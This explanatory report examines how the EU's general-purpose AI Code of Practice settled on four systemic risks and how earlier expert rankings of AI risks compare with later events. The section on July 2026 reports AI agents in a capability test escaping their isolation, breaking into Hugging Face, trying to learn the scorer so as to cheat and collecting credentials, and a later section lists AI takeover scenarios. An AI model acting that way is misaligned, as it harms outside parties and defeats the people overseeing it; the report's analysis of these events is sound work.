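Nearly 1,000 people took part in the opening meeting on 30 September 2024, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Participants could join four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on systemic risk. Thirteen chairs and vice-chairs wrote the text. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models, chose them for their expertise, experience and independence, and considered gender and geography. They were not allowed to have a financial interest in the outcome.

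Nine of the thirteen wrote the part on systemic risk. The chairs of the three groups were Matthias Samwald, a professor in Austria who works on testing AI models; Yoshua Bengio, a leading machine-learning researcher; and Marietje Schaake, a technology-policy specialist at Stanford. According to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, two of the vice-chairs had worked at the UK's AI Safety Institute, one as a co-founder, and others came from AI governance or risk management. The talk doesn't describe any of the nine as a specialist in discrimination or human rights law, but it gives each only a few words, so this is weak evidence that the group lacked that knowledge.

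The drafters consulted participants in writing three times before the third draft. They received 427 submissions to an opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. They also held working group meetings and separate workshops for companies that make general-purpose models.

As in a Delphi study, participants gave written answers over several rounds, with a new text after each. But in its feedback form, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the EU AI Office did not ask them to rate any risk. For each part of the draft, they could say that it should be removed, that it needed substantial or light editing, or that it was close to where it needed to be. They could explain their answer in up to 2,000 characters for the rules on transparency and copyright, but only 500, or about 80 words, for the list of systemic risks. The form included questions about which risks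 the drafters should add to the main list and what makes a risk systemic. Participants had two weeks to reply.

The AI Office kept the replies confidential. The drafters explained their changes in short notes, citing "many respondents" or "stakeholder feedback" but rarely giving numbers. For example, they renamed "loss of control" as "loss of human oversight" in the second draft and changed it back in the third because stakeholders had found the original clearer. Outsiders can't tell how many people asked for this. A Delphi study would have shown the panel how opinion was divided, but here participants saw mainly the drafters' interpretation of the feedback.

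### From six risks to four

*EU AI Office publishes a first draft*, a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, gives the six risks on the first list. The table traces each one to the final text.

| Risk | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Main list | Main list | Main list | Main list |
| Cyber offence | Main list | Main list | Main list | Main list |
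| Manipulation | Main list | Main list | Main list | Main list |
| Loss of control | Main list | Main list, as "loss of human oversight" | Main list | Main list |
| AI that automates AI research | Main list | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
| Large-scale discrimination | Main list | Main list, if illegal | For "potential consideration" | An example to draw on |

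In December, the drafters removed the separate entry for automated AI research but kept it as an example under another heading. Discrimination is the only one of the six they removed from the main list entirely.

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) had already narrowed the entry on discrimination to illegal discrimination on a large scale, such as when a model's bias affects many automated decisions about people's lives. The entry excluded deliberate misuse of a model and lawful free expression.

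The drafters also published their criteria in December. Besides the legal definition, they considered whether a risk could develop quickly, set off other harms, be hard to reverse, or let a few people do great damage. An engineered pathogen fits all four. Discrimination fits them less well because it often builds up slowly through many decisions, although a rejected applicant may never get that job or loan.

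Three practical criteria favoured risks that were already well known. Major international documents had to sufficiently recognise the risk, model makers had to be able to assess it, and existing work had to show that at least some aspects of it could be assessed. These conditions are sensible for a rule that companies must follow within months, since requiring tests that nobody can perform achieves little. But they would have excluded a hazard that only a few experts had noticed, and given companies some influence over the list through what they had already chosen to test. The drafters dropped the practical criteria in March, explaining that these considerations might change and could depend on a company's circumstances.

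Changes to the wording of the entries also affected what companies would have to look for. In December, manipulation included large-scale election interference. The March version applied only if a person made a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way likely to cause significant large-scale harm. The final version covers distorting beliefs as well as behaviour. A campaign that convinced millions of people of something false, without changing any identifiable decision, would fit the final entry more easily than the March one.

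### The dispute over discrimination

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) moved discrimination to a list of "other types of risks for potential consideration", alongside privacy, child sexual abuse material, the environment and democratic processes. Most of these were already on a secondary list in the December draft, but that draft would have committed companies to considering them. The drafters said they had focused the main list on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They called some of the omitted risks serious, but thought other laws, such as the EU's data-protection and online-platform rules, dealt with them better. They also didn't want to commit companies to a fixed set of risks and tests while so much was uncertain.

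In December, the same thirteen people had thought that discrimination belonged on the main list. The AI Act hadn't changed since then, so they had changed either their reading of it or the weight they gave to other considerations.

Sixteen organisations and individuals, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, ARTICLE 19 and the children's-rights group 5Rights, objected in *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a letter to the Commission's executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen. They argued that companies would no longer have to investigate which risks their models posed and could choose from a list instead. Outside assessors would then examine only the risks the companies had chosen.

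The signatories answered three arguments for the change, including that the Code should make compliance easy by building on safety frameworks many companies already used. They replied that all but one of the frameworks the drafters had cited did not meaningfully address human rights or child sexual abuse material. If so, a Code based on industry practice would have the same gaps.

Another argument was that discrimination arises in finished products, such as hiring software, so the firms that build them should deal with it. The signatories replied that the way a company trains and adjusts a model also affects people's rights, and that the Act makes model makers responsible for systemic risks even when others have duties too. This reply is strong where a firm buys access to a model it can't inspect or retrain, but weaker where the harm depends mainly on what the firm does with the model. Existing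 laws against discrimination don't settle the question either, because cyberattacks and chemical weapons are also illegal. The drafters' case depends on whether the discrimination laws place duties on the people best able to prevent the harm.

The third argument was the strict reading of "specific". The signatories pointed out that the definition names fundamental rights, and that members of the European Parliament and the Spanish presidency, who had negotiated the Act, had written to the Commission with similar concerns. But that reference is in the condition about impact, so it shows that harm to rights can be systemic, not that every such harm is specific to advanced models.

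CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), a brief from a digital-rights group, cites research finding that larger models understood a US dialect better but were more biased against its speakers. If that pattern holds for other groups and for the newest models, some discrimination would meet even the strict test, because it would depend on the capabilities of large models.

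Some participants also suspected that the drafters were trying to please companies. The signatories of the letter feared that the chairs were under "huge pressure" to shorten the Code so that more companies would sign it. Tech Policy Press' *Human rights are universal, not optional* reports that a participant in a civil-society workshop spoke of the need to reduce the requirements on AI companies so that Europe wouldn't miss out on innovation. One anonymous remark doesn't prove why discrimination moved, but the drafters did have an incentive to please companies, because the Code is voluntary and protects people only if companies sign it. Survey organisers don't need the approval of the companies whose products the experts are rating.

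Companies didn't all want the same list. In *EU AI Act* (2024), Hugging Face, which hosts AI models that anyone can download, objected that the first draft gave too much attention to remote and speculative risks as large developers defined them. In its comments on the third draft, it argued that the four remaining risks would shut out smaller developers and researchers. It welcomed the plan for regular updates, because companies could then concentrate on more immediate problems instead of predicting what AI would be like years later. The civil-society groups also disliked the narrower list, but they were worried about people's rights rather than the burden on small developers.

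CAIDP, a policy group, belonged to three of the four working groups but still complained publicly that the third draft had moved further from the spirit of the Act. In an expert survey, its low rating would have lowered the average, but in this negotiation the drafters could either take the objection into account or leave the text as it was.

### What the final list requires

The final Code, which the AI Office published on 10 July 2025, restored some of what the objectors had lost. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out two ways a risk can become a company's responsibility.

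Every company that signs must treat four "specified systemic risks" as applying to its model:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: the model makes attacks or accidents easier or more damaging.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model.
- Cyber offence: the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- Harmful manipulation: the model helps somebody distort the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or important decision-makers.

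Each company must also list other risks that could be systemic. It starts from the five kinds of harm named in the Act and draws on a set of examples, such as discrimination, privacy, the environment and child sexual abuse material. It then analyses each risk to decide whether it is systemic. Concentration of power was added to the examples after the third draft.

For every risk it identifies, a company must write scenarios, test the model, estimate the risk and decide whether it is acceptable, normally with independent evaluators involved. If a company's new model has no obvious hacking ability but favours some groups of job applicants, the company must still fully assess it for cyber offence. It must also consider the risk of discrimination, but it can stop there if it concludes that the bias is not specific to the model's advanced capabilities. This requirement is firmer than "potential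 consideration", but the company still makes the first decision on the question that had divided the participants.

*EU AI Act* (2025), a guide by the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes the Code as a voluntary tool for showing compliance. According to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*, a web page about the process, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Anthropic had committed to signing by 30 July 2025, while Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign still has to assess systemic risks under the Act, but it hasn't promised to treat these four as systemic. The AI Office had already warned, in a note in the second draft, that systemic risk must mean the same thing for every company, so the list might belong in official guidelines instead.

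The rules on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The list can change, and in the third draft the chairs recommended a review every two years and a faster procedure for emergencies, in which the AI Office would review an update after it took effect.

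### Two lists that did not need signatures

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology took a broader approach in its generative AI profile of July 2024, known as NIST AI 600-1. Its twelve risks are weapons information, invented facts, dangerous or hateful content, privacy, environmental damage, bias, people's relationship with AI systems, false information, computer security, intellectual property, obscene or abusive content, and faults inherited from suppliers. The profile lists them alphabetically by official name, so the order does not indicate priority. It has a separate entry for bias but not for loss of control, which is the reverse of the EU's final list.

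The profile is guidance for any organisation that develops or uses generative AI. The institute could include a risk without showing that it was specific to the most advanced models, and without adding a duty that a company might refuse to sign up to. This made a longer list easier to agree on, but such a list gives an organisation little help in deciding where to start.

The International AI Safety Report, whose second edition appeared in February 2026, reviews the evidence without setting rules. Bengio chaired it, and more than 100 experts contributed. Governments nominate members of an advisory panel that comments on drafts, but the writers decide what goes in. When researchers disagree, as they do about loss of control, the writers can describe the competing views and the evidence for each. The Code's drafters couldn't treat discrimination this way, because a company needs to know whether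 a duty applies to it.

Bengio worked on both that report and the Code, and in December 2024 the Code's drafters listed the report's interim version among the documents they used to judge whether a risk was widely recognised. Agreement between the two therefore isn't independent confirmation that they chose the right risks. The civil-society groups cited the January 2025 edition against the drafters, because it described biased output, privacy violations and sexual abuse material as well-established harms of general-purpose AI. Because the report covers many risks, it could support either side of the argument about which few to make compulsory.

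### Did expert surveys shape the EU list?

There is little sign that an expert panel's ranking decided which risks entered the Code. The international documents that the drafters named in December 2024 were reviews, principles and policy reports. One was the interim report of the UN's advisory body on AI, which came out before the UN's survey of AI experts. The 272-expert study began two months after the final Code appeared. Experts influenced the list mainly as drafters and participants, and through earlier reports.

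Two studies by Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning and research organisation, and his colleagues came closest to the drafters' question. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 86 papers, chosen from 1,781 documents, and found 13 categories of systemic risk and 50 contributing sources. It treated systemic risks as large-scale threats to whole societies or economies. This leaves out the Act's condition that the risk be specific to advanced capabilities, which helps explain why the paper has more categories than the four the drafters settled on.

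The other study, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), did survey experts. It is dated 14 November 2024, the day the Code's first draft came out, so the drafters can't have used the published version for that draft. Seventy-six specialists in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, weapons, and discrimination and bias rated 27 measures for reducing systemic risks. They favoured outside scrutiny, testing before harm occurs, and transparency. These results could have informed the Code's rules on external evaluation, but they don't show which risks should come first, because the experts rated measures rather than risks.

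The four EU risks match some expert rankings better than others. "Weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities", two of the five most severe risks in the 272-expert study, overlap heavily with the EU's four. Large majorities of the machine-learning researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues were concerned about manipulation of public opinion and engineered viruses. But when Ojanen and colleagues asked European experts about risks to democracy, the experts ranked concentration of power first and discrimination third, and neither is among the EU's four. Loss of control is one of the four, although fewer than half of the UN's respondents were worried that it would get substantially worse within 18 months.

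Some of these differences arise because model makers can test for only some risks. A company can test whether its model helps someone make a pathogen, but testing the model will not show whether the company is becoming too powerful. Concentration of power and competition between developers may be poor candidates for a list of compulsory model tests, even if they are among the gravest risks. Other laws, such as competition law, may address them better.

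The rankings can't show whether the drafters were right about discrimination, because the panels rated how serious, likely or worrying each risk was. None considered the legal test, which is how far a risk depends on the capabilities of the most advanced models. A future panel could rate each risk twice, once for an ordinary model and once for one of the most capable. Equal scores for discrimination would support the drafters' decision, while a much higher score for the more capable model would strengthen the case for putting discrimination back on the main list.

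## How have rankings made before 2022 compared with later events?

Later events can sometimes show whether a list of AI risks was right, which the surveys or negotiations that produced it cannot do. Experts ranked several kinds of AI risk before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and enough time has passed to check some of their judgements. They were right that criminals would use AI to impersonate people. They were less sure that AI could carry out large cyberattacks, which it has since done. Most of the other items on their lists still can't be judged.

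### What a fair test needs

Anyone comparing a ranking with later events needs to know when the experts rated the risks and when the ranking was published. If experts rate risks in 2019 and the organisers publish the ranking in 2020, a fraud that happens in between counts as a successful forecast only if the ranking is dated from the experts' ratings.

Testing a ranking also requires knowing how far ahead the experts were looking. If they were looking 15 years ahead from 2019, a risk that has happened by 2026 counts in their favour, but it's too early to count the others against them.

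Somebody other than the panel should choose the outcome measure, preferably before looking at the data. Someone who chooses among case counts, financial losses and deaths after seeing the data can often find a measure that makes the ranking look more accurate.

Prevention is harder to allow for, because a warning that worked can look like a false alarm. UCL's *‘Deepfakes’ ranked as most serious AI crime threat* (2020), a press release about a workshop at University College London, says policymakers need to anticipate crimes so that they can act before new "crime harvests" occur. A tester can record what people did in response to a warning, and compare places that acted with places that didn't. But the tester should accept prevention as an explanation only if somebody can name the measure and show how it stopped the harm, since otherwise prevention would excuse any failed forecast.

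A panel's record means little without a baseline. Experts who only list existing problems may do well, because many problems continue.

### Scoring an order

Suppose experts ranked five risks, and a tester later ranks the same risks by the harm they did:

| Risk | Experts' rank | Rank by number of cases | Rank by money lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 5 |
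| D | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 4 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two orders are. The tester takes the difference between the two ranks of each risk, d, squares it, adds up the squares and calculates:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of risks. Identical orders give 1 and reversed ones give −1.

For cases, the squared differences are 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1, which add up to 4, so ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. For money, they are 4, 1, 4, 4 and 1, which add up to 14, so ρ is 1 − 84/120, or 0.3. The experts therefore look skilled if the tester counts cases but mediocre if the tester counts money. Counting deaths might give a third result, or no useful result if most of the risks had caused no deaths.

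Five risks are too few to prove much. A random order would score at least 0.8 about 7 per cent of the time and at least 0.3 about 34 per cent of the time. The formula also gives a mistake at the top of the list no more weight than one at the bottom, although an organisation that can tackle only one risk cares mostly about the top.

### Twenty crimes that AI might make easier

The UCL workshop produced an unusually detailed early ranking. In February 2019, 31 people spent two days assessing crimes that AI might make possible over the next 15 years. Fourteen were academics, ten came from the police, defence and government, and seven from companies. Most worked in the UK.

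They split into six groups, and each group sorted the crimes four times: by harm, by profit to the criminal, by how achievable the crime was and by how hard it would be to stop. They did this on a grid of 16 squares in seven columns, with one square at each end and four in the middle. A group therefore had to pick out the few most extreme crimes but didn't have to argue about the exact order of the middling ones. The organisers averaged the groups' results and combined the four scores:

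threat = the smaller of (achievability + difficulty of stopping) and (harm + profit)

A crime scored highly only if it was both likely to succeed and damaging. For example, a crime with a first sum of 3 and a second sum of −1 scored −1. The organisers sorted the crimes into eight levels to avoid false precision, and described them as high, medium or low concern. They said there were 18 categories but described 20.

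In the table below, "matched" means some real events fit the description. "Not matched so far" means there is no well-known case, and one would be hard to miss. "Undecidable" means the crime could be happening unnoticed, or outsiders usually can't tell what part AI played.

| Concern in 2019 | Crime | Compared with events up to 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High | Audio and video impersonation (ranked first) | Matched |
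| High | Driverless vehicles as weapons | Not matched so far |
| High | Tailored phishing | Matched in part |
| High | Disrupting AI-controlled systems | Undecidable |
| High | Large-scale blackmail | Undecidable |
| High | Fake news written by AI | Matched, but its effect on voters is undecidable |
| Medium | Criminals obtaining military robots | Not matched so far |
| Medium | "Snake oil", or fraudulent AI services | Undecidable |
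| Medium | Poisoning the data that AI learns from | Undecidable |
| Medium | Learning-based cyberattacks | Matched in part |
| Medium | Autonomous attack drones | Undecidable |
| Medium | Shutting people out of online services | Undecidable |
| Medium | Tricking face recognition | Undecidable |
| Medium | Crashing financial markets | Not matched so far |
| Low | Exploiting biases in algorithms | Matched, but already widespread in 2019 |
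| Low | Burglar robots | Not matched so far |
| Low | Evading detection by AI | Undecidable |
| Low | Fake reviews written by AI | Undecidable |
| Low | AI-assisted stalking | Undecidable |
| Low | Forgery of art or music (ranked last) | Undecidable |

Three of the six high-concern crimes have happened at least in part, compared with two of the other 14. That is a mildly good result for the workshop, but 11 of the 20 items can't be judged either way. The delegates also ranked how serious a threat each crime was, and a match shows only that the crime has happened. Journalists and researchers may also notice a cloned voice sooner than poisoned data.

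The evidence is best for impersonation. *Warning*, a study of whether people can recognise fake speech, describes two early frauds. In 2019, criminals cloned a manager's voice and persuaded the head of a UK-based firm to transfer €220,000 to a supposed supplier in Hungary. In 2020, a bank manager in Hong Kong heard what sounded like a company director he knew asking for transfers of $35 million, and sent $400,000 before he realised something was wrong. At least the first fraud happened before UCL published the ranking in August 2020, so it counts as correctly forecast only if the forecast is dated from the workshop.

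The delegates also expected impersonation to be hard to stop. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) supports this. Participants thought a cloned voice and the real one belonged to the same person about 80 per cent of the time, and correctly identified a voice as AI-generated only about 60 per cent of the time.

Others had already predicted impersonation. *Artificial Intelligence Crime*, a 2019 review that didn't rank its threats, described a way to rob banks that it had found in the literature. Criminals would use social media bots to collect personal data, then forge an identity good enough to get a transaction approved. The workshop also ranked impersonation first, which is much harder to check than the prediction itself. Checking it would require knowing how much criminals took with cloned voices and how much with phishing or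 blackmail, but, as with insurance claims, it is often hard to prove that a criminal used AI. Total fraud losses don't help, because they could rise or fall for reasons unrelated to AI.

Later events only partly match the workshop's description of phishing. Participants imagined messages that exploit each victim's weaknesses, sent by systems that learn which wording works best. *Extended editorial*, a journal article on fraud against older people, reports that fraudsters already use language models to write more persuasive scripts. It describes the use of AI to pick out the most vulnerable victims as likely, but not as already happening.

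Attacks using driverless vehicles are the clearest example of a high-ranked threat that hasn't appeared. The delegates rated these attacks as highly achievable, although fully driverless vehicles were not yet available. They also thought the barriers and traffic restrictions already used against ordinary vehicles would work against driverless ones. Because those defences existed before the warning, it shouldn't be credited with preventing attacks. The forecast runs until 2034, so it may still come true.

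The delegates ranked forgery last because they thought AI could do little more than imitate the look of great painters in digital images. Programs that generate pictures and songs are now widely available, so that reason no longer holds for music or digital art, though it still holds for oil paintings. The delegates ranked stalking low because each case harms one person, even though they accepted that the harm could be extreme. Later events can't prove that judgement wrong, because it depends on how much weight to give to many separate victims.

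The most obvious omissions from the list of 20 crimes are making fake sexual images of real people and making child sexual abuse material. The International AI Safety Report of January 2025 described sexual abuse material as a well-established harm of general-purpose AI. A rank correlation would not show these omissions, because it compares only risks that are on both lists.

### The break-ins of July 2026

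The delegates put learning-based cyberattacks in the middle group. They pictured AI probing many systems in parallel and then attacking several at once. They thought such attacks would be harmful and profitable, but were less certain that anyone could carry them out.

In July 2026, AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, did something very similar without any criminal's help. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and, in most cases, from one another. The agents found a way to leave messages in a shared service for installing software, and used flaws in that service to get online. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical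 report, they ran code on 41 of the company's dataset-server workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents were on the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and had over a thousand very long transcripts to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

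The agents were trying to get a passing score. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from that group. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, while OpenAI emphasises their search for solutions, but both accounts describe an attempt to cheat.

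The break-in matches the workshop's description of the technique but not of the offender, because every crime on the list had a human offender. OpenAI had also switched off some safeguards to measure what its models could do. The break-in is therefore strong evidence that such attacks are feasible, which the delegates doubted, but it provides little evidence of how often criminals carry them out.

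OpenAI's timeline also shows how easily someone checking a ranking against later events could misjudge a risk that somebody prevented. An agent first tried to get online through the shared service on 8 May. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and getting online when they shouldn't have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several such signs. If the staff had stopped the test and fixed the underlying problem in June, Hugging Face would probably have been safe, and outsiders compiling a table like the one above might have marked the risk "not matched".

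More recent rankings have not been clearly more or less accurate. Experts in the UN's 2024 survey ranked unintended actions by autonomous AI near the bottom, but they were asked about an 18-month period that ended eight months before the break-in, so the break-in doesn't contradict them. Still, a government that took the low rank as a reason to ignore the problem in general would have been unprepared. The break-in is consistent with "dangerous capabilities" ranking first in the 272-expert study, though it was far from catastrophic on that study's scale.

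OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". Anyone testing earlier rankings against such incidents would need comparable records of all of them, including small ones. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to establish which models were involved, what safeguards were active and how the agents' reasoning developed. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, but thinks a narrower one could provide the basic facts sooner. With those facts, people outside the companies could also judge whether the experts' warnings about the companies' products came true.

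### Rankings that events can't test

In August 2020, researchers asked 135 specialists in AI safety and governance to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe. The 75 who replied estimated how likely it was that each of these scenarios was the cause:

- a single hostile AI system quickly takes over the world
- several AI systems seek influence and then fail catastrophically, leaving people extinct or powerless
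- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, so people permanently lose some control over the future
- developments in AI make a war much worse
- somebody deliberately misuses AI
- another scenario

"Another scenario" came first, with a median of 20 per cent. The medians for the other five scenarios were all between 10 and 12.5 per cent, so the specialists as a group had almost no order of priority, though many individuals did. Each scenario received 70 per cent or more from at least one respondent, and 89 per cent of respondents gave at least two scenarios 10 per cent or less.

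None of the six items can be judged against later events, because the survey set no time horizon and its question applies only if a catastrophe happens. If one did, there might be nobody left to check the answers. The respondents seem to have known that they had little evidence, since their median confidence in their estimates was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

Events can still show whether the individual steps of a scenario are realistic. The agents of July 2026 pursued a score instead of the work the test was meant to measure, as in the third scenario. Some also collected passwords and access because these might be useful to the group later, which is a small step towards the second scenario. Neither behavior was close to a catastrophe, and believers in either scenario could cite the incident as support.

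The 2019 European ethics panel's ranking is nearly as hard to test, because no later event could show that it was right to put lack of transparency first.

### Technology in the global risk surveys

In September and October 2016, the World Economic Forum asked nearly 900 experts about 12 emerging technologies. Respondents thought AI and robotics had by far the most negative consequences (World Economic Forum, *What new technologies carry the biggest risks?*, 2017). They also ranked AI and robotics as most in need of better governance, followed by biotechnologies, then energy capture, storage and transmission, then blockchain (World Economic Forum, 2016).

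The EU and others have since passed laws on AI, which suggests the respondents were right about governance. It is unclear whether AI has also done the most damage of the 12 technologies, because there is no agreed measure of damage. Counting the money people lost in cryptocurrency frauds, for example, might put blockchain ahead.

The Forum's main ranking is less useful because it had no separate entry for AI. The 2018 list had "adverse consequences of technological advances". A similar entry in 2021 covered AI, biotechnology, geo-engineering, quantum computing and more, according to the definition quoted by GARP, an association of risk managers. This entry never reached the top five for likelihood or impact between 2012 and 2021, but because it combined several technologies, its low rank doesn't show where AI alone would have ranked.

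The last edition before 2022 was the World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2021* (2021), which had six technology entries. More than 650 people rated each risk's likelihood and impact over ten years, and said when it would become a critical threat to the world. These were the results:

| Entry | Likelihood | Impact | When it would become critical | Compared with later events |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
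| Concentration of digital power | 6th | Outside the top ten | Not in the published lists | Undecidable |
| Digital inequality | 7th | Outside the top ten | Within 2 years (38%) | Undecidable |
| Cybersecurity failure | 9th | Outside the top ten | Within 2 years (39%) or in 3 to 5 (49%) | Matched, but already common |
| Breakdown of IT infrastructure | Outside the top ten | 10th | In 3 to 5 years (53%) | Matched |
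| Failure to govern technology | Outside the top ten | Outside the top ten | In 3 to 5 years (48%) | Undecidable |
| Adverse technological advances, including AI | Outside the top ten | Outside the top ten | In 5 to 10 years (50%) | Undecidable |

The risk that best matches later events is the breakdown of IT infrastructure. In July 2024, three and a half years after the report came out, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers around the world. No attacker or AI system was responsible. The July 2026 break-ins happened five and a half years after the report, within the period when half the respondents expected harmful new technologies to become a critical threat to the world. But one intrusion is not a threat on that scale, and the period lasts until about 2031.

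The same survey also missed two large risks outside technology. Neither war between states nor price instability made the top ten for likelihood or impact. By the end of 2022, Russia had launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and inflation in many countries had reached its highest level for decades. Both risks became critical sooner than the three to five years that about half the respondents had expected for each.

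### Pandemics and conservation

An organisation can identify a risk and still rank it too low, as the Forum did with pandemics. The Forum warned in its 2006 report of a "lethal flu" that global travel would spread, with severe effects on tourism, manufacturing and supply chains. In 2007 it described a pandemic made worse by "infodemics", or floods of misinformation. After Covid-19 arrived, the Forum pointed out in *The World Needs to Wake Up to Long-Term Risks* (2021) that it had been highlighting the danger since 2006.

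The survey respondents paid much less attention to infectious disease. In the nine editions from 2012 to 2020, it never made the top five for likelihood and made the top five for impact only once, in 2015, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa had been in the news for months. In the 2021 edition, with the pandemic under way, it ranked first for impact and fourth for likelihood.

The low likelihood rankings may have been reasonable. A pandemic with a 20 per cent chance of happening in a decade will still happen in about one decade out of five, so a single pandemic can't show whether an estimate of 20 per cent was too low. The impact rankings are harder to defend. By January 2021, Covid-19 had killed more than two million people, and economists expected world output for 2020 to have shrunk by 4.4 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent in the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009. Some higher-ranked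 risks, such as weapons of mass destruction, might have been even worse, but they didn't happen, so there is no actual impact to compare with the pandemic's.

Conservation researchers have checked one of their own lists more systematically. In 2009, they carried out a horizon scan, a search for little-known developments that might have large effects on wildlife and nature, and chose 15. *Ten Years On* reviews what had become of them after ten annual scans:

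| Outcome | Topics |
| --- | --- |
| Widespread attention and effects | 5 |
| Moderate effects | 6 |
| Low effects | 1 |
| Not emerged | 3 |

Eleven of the 15 topics had at least moderate effects. The five most successful included microplastic pollution and synthetic meat. Few people knew about these topics at the time, so the result is impressive and suggests that experts can be good at spotting hazards early.

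It is weaker evidence about ranking, because the researchers checked whether each topic had become important, not whether the 15 were in the right order. They were also assessing their own work. They looked at scientific papers and news coverage, which measure attention more directly than harm, and the scan itself may have attracted some of that attention. A stricter test would include topics the 2009 group considered and rejected. If those had become important just as often, the group would have shown no skill in choosing.

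Another conservation study, *Ten-year assessment of the 100 priority questions for global biodiversity conservation*, examined whether researchers had followed up earlier priorities. It found that some questions considered highly relevant had been the focus of relatively few review articles over the decade. Many of these concerned the management of rivers, lakes and other freshwater ecosystems, or the effects of conservation measures. A topic can therefore stay near the top of experts' lists for ten years without getting much research, so if a highly ranked AI risk has done little harm, that doesn't necessarily mean anyone acted on the warning.
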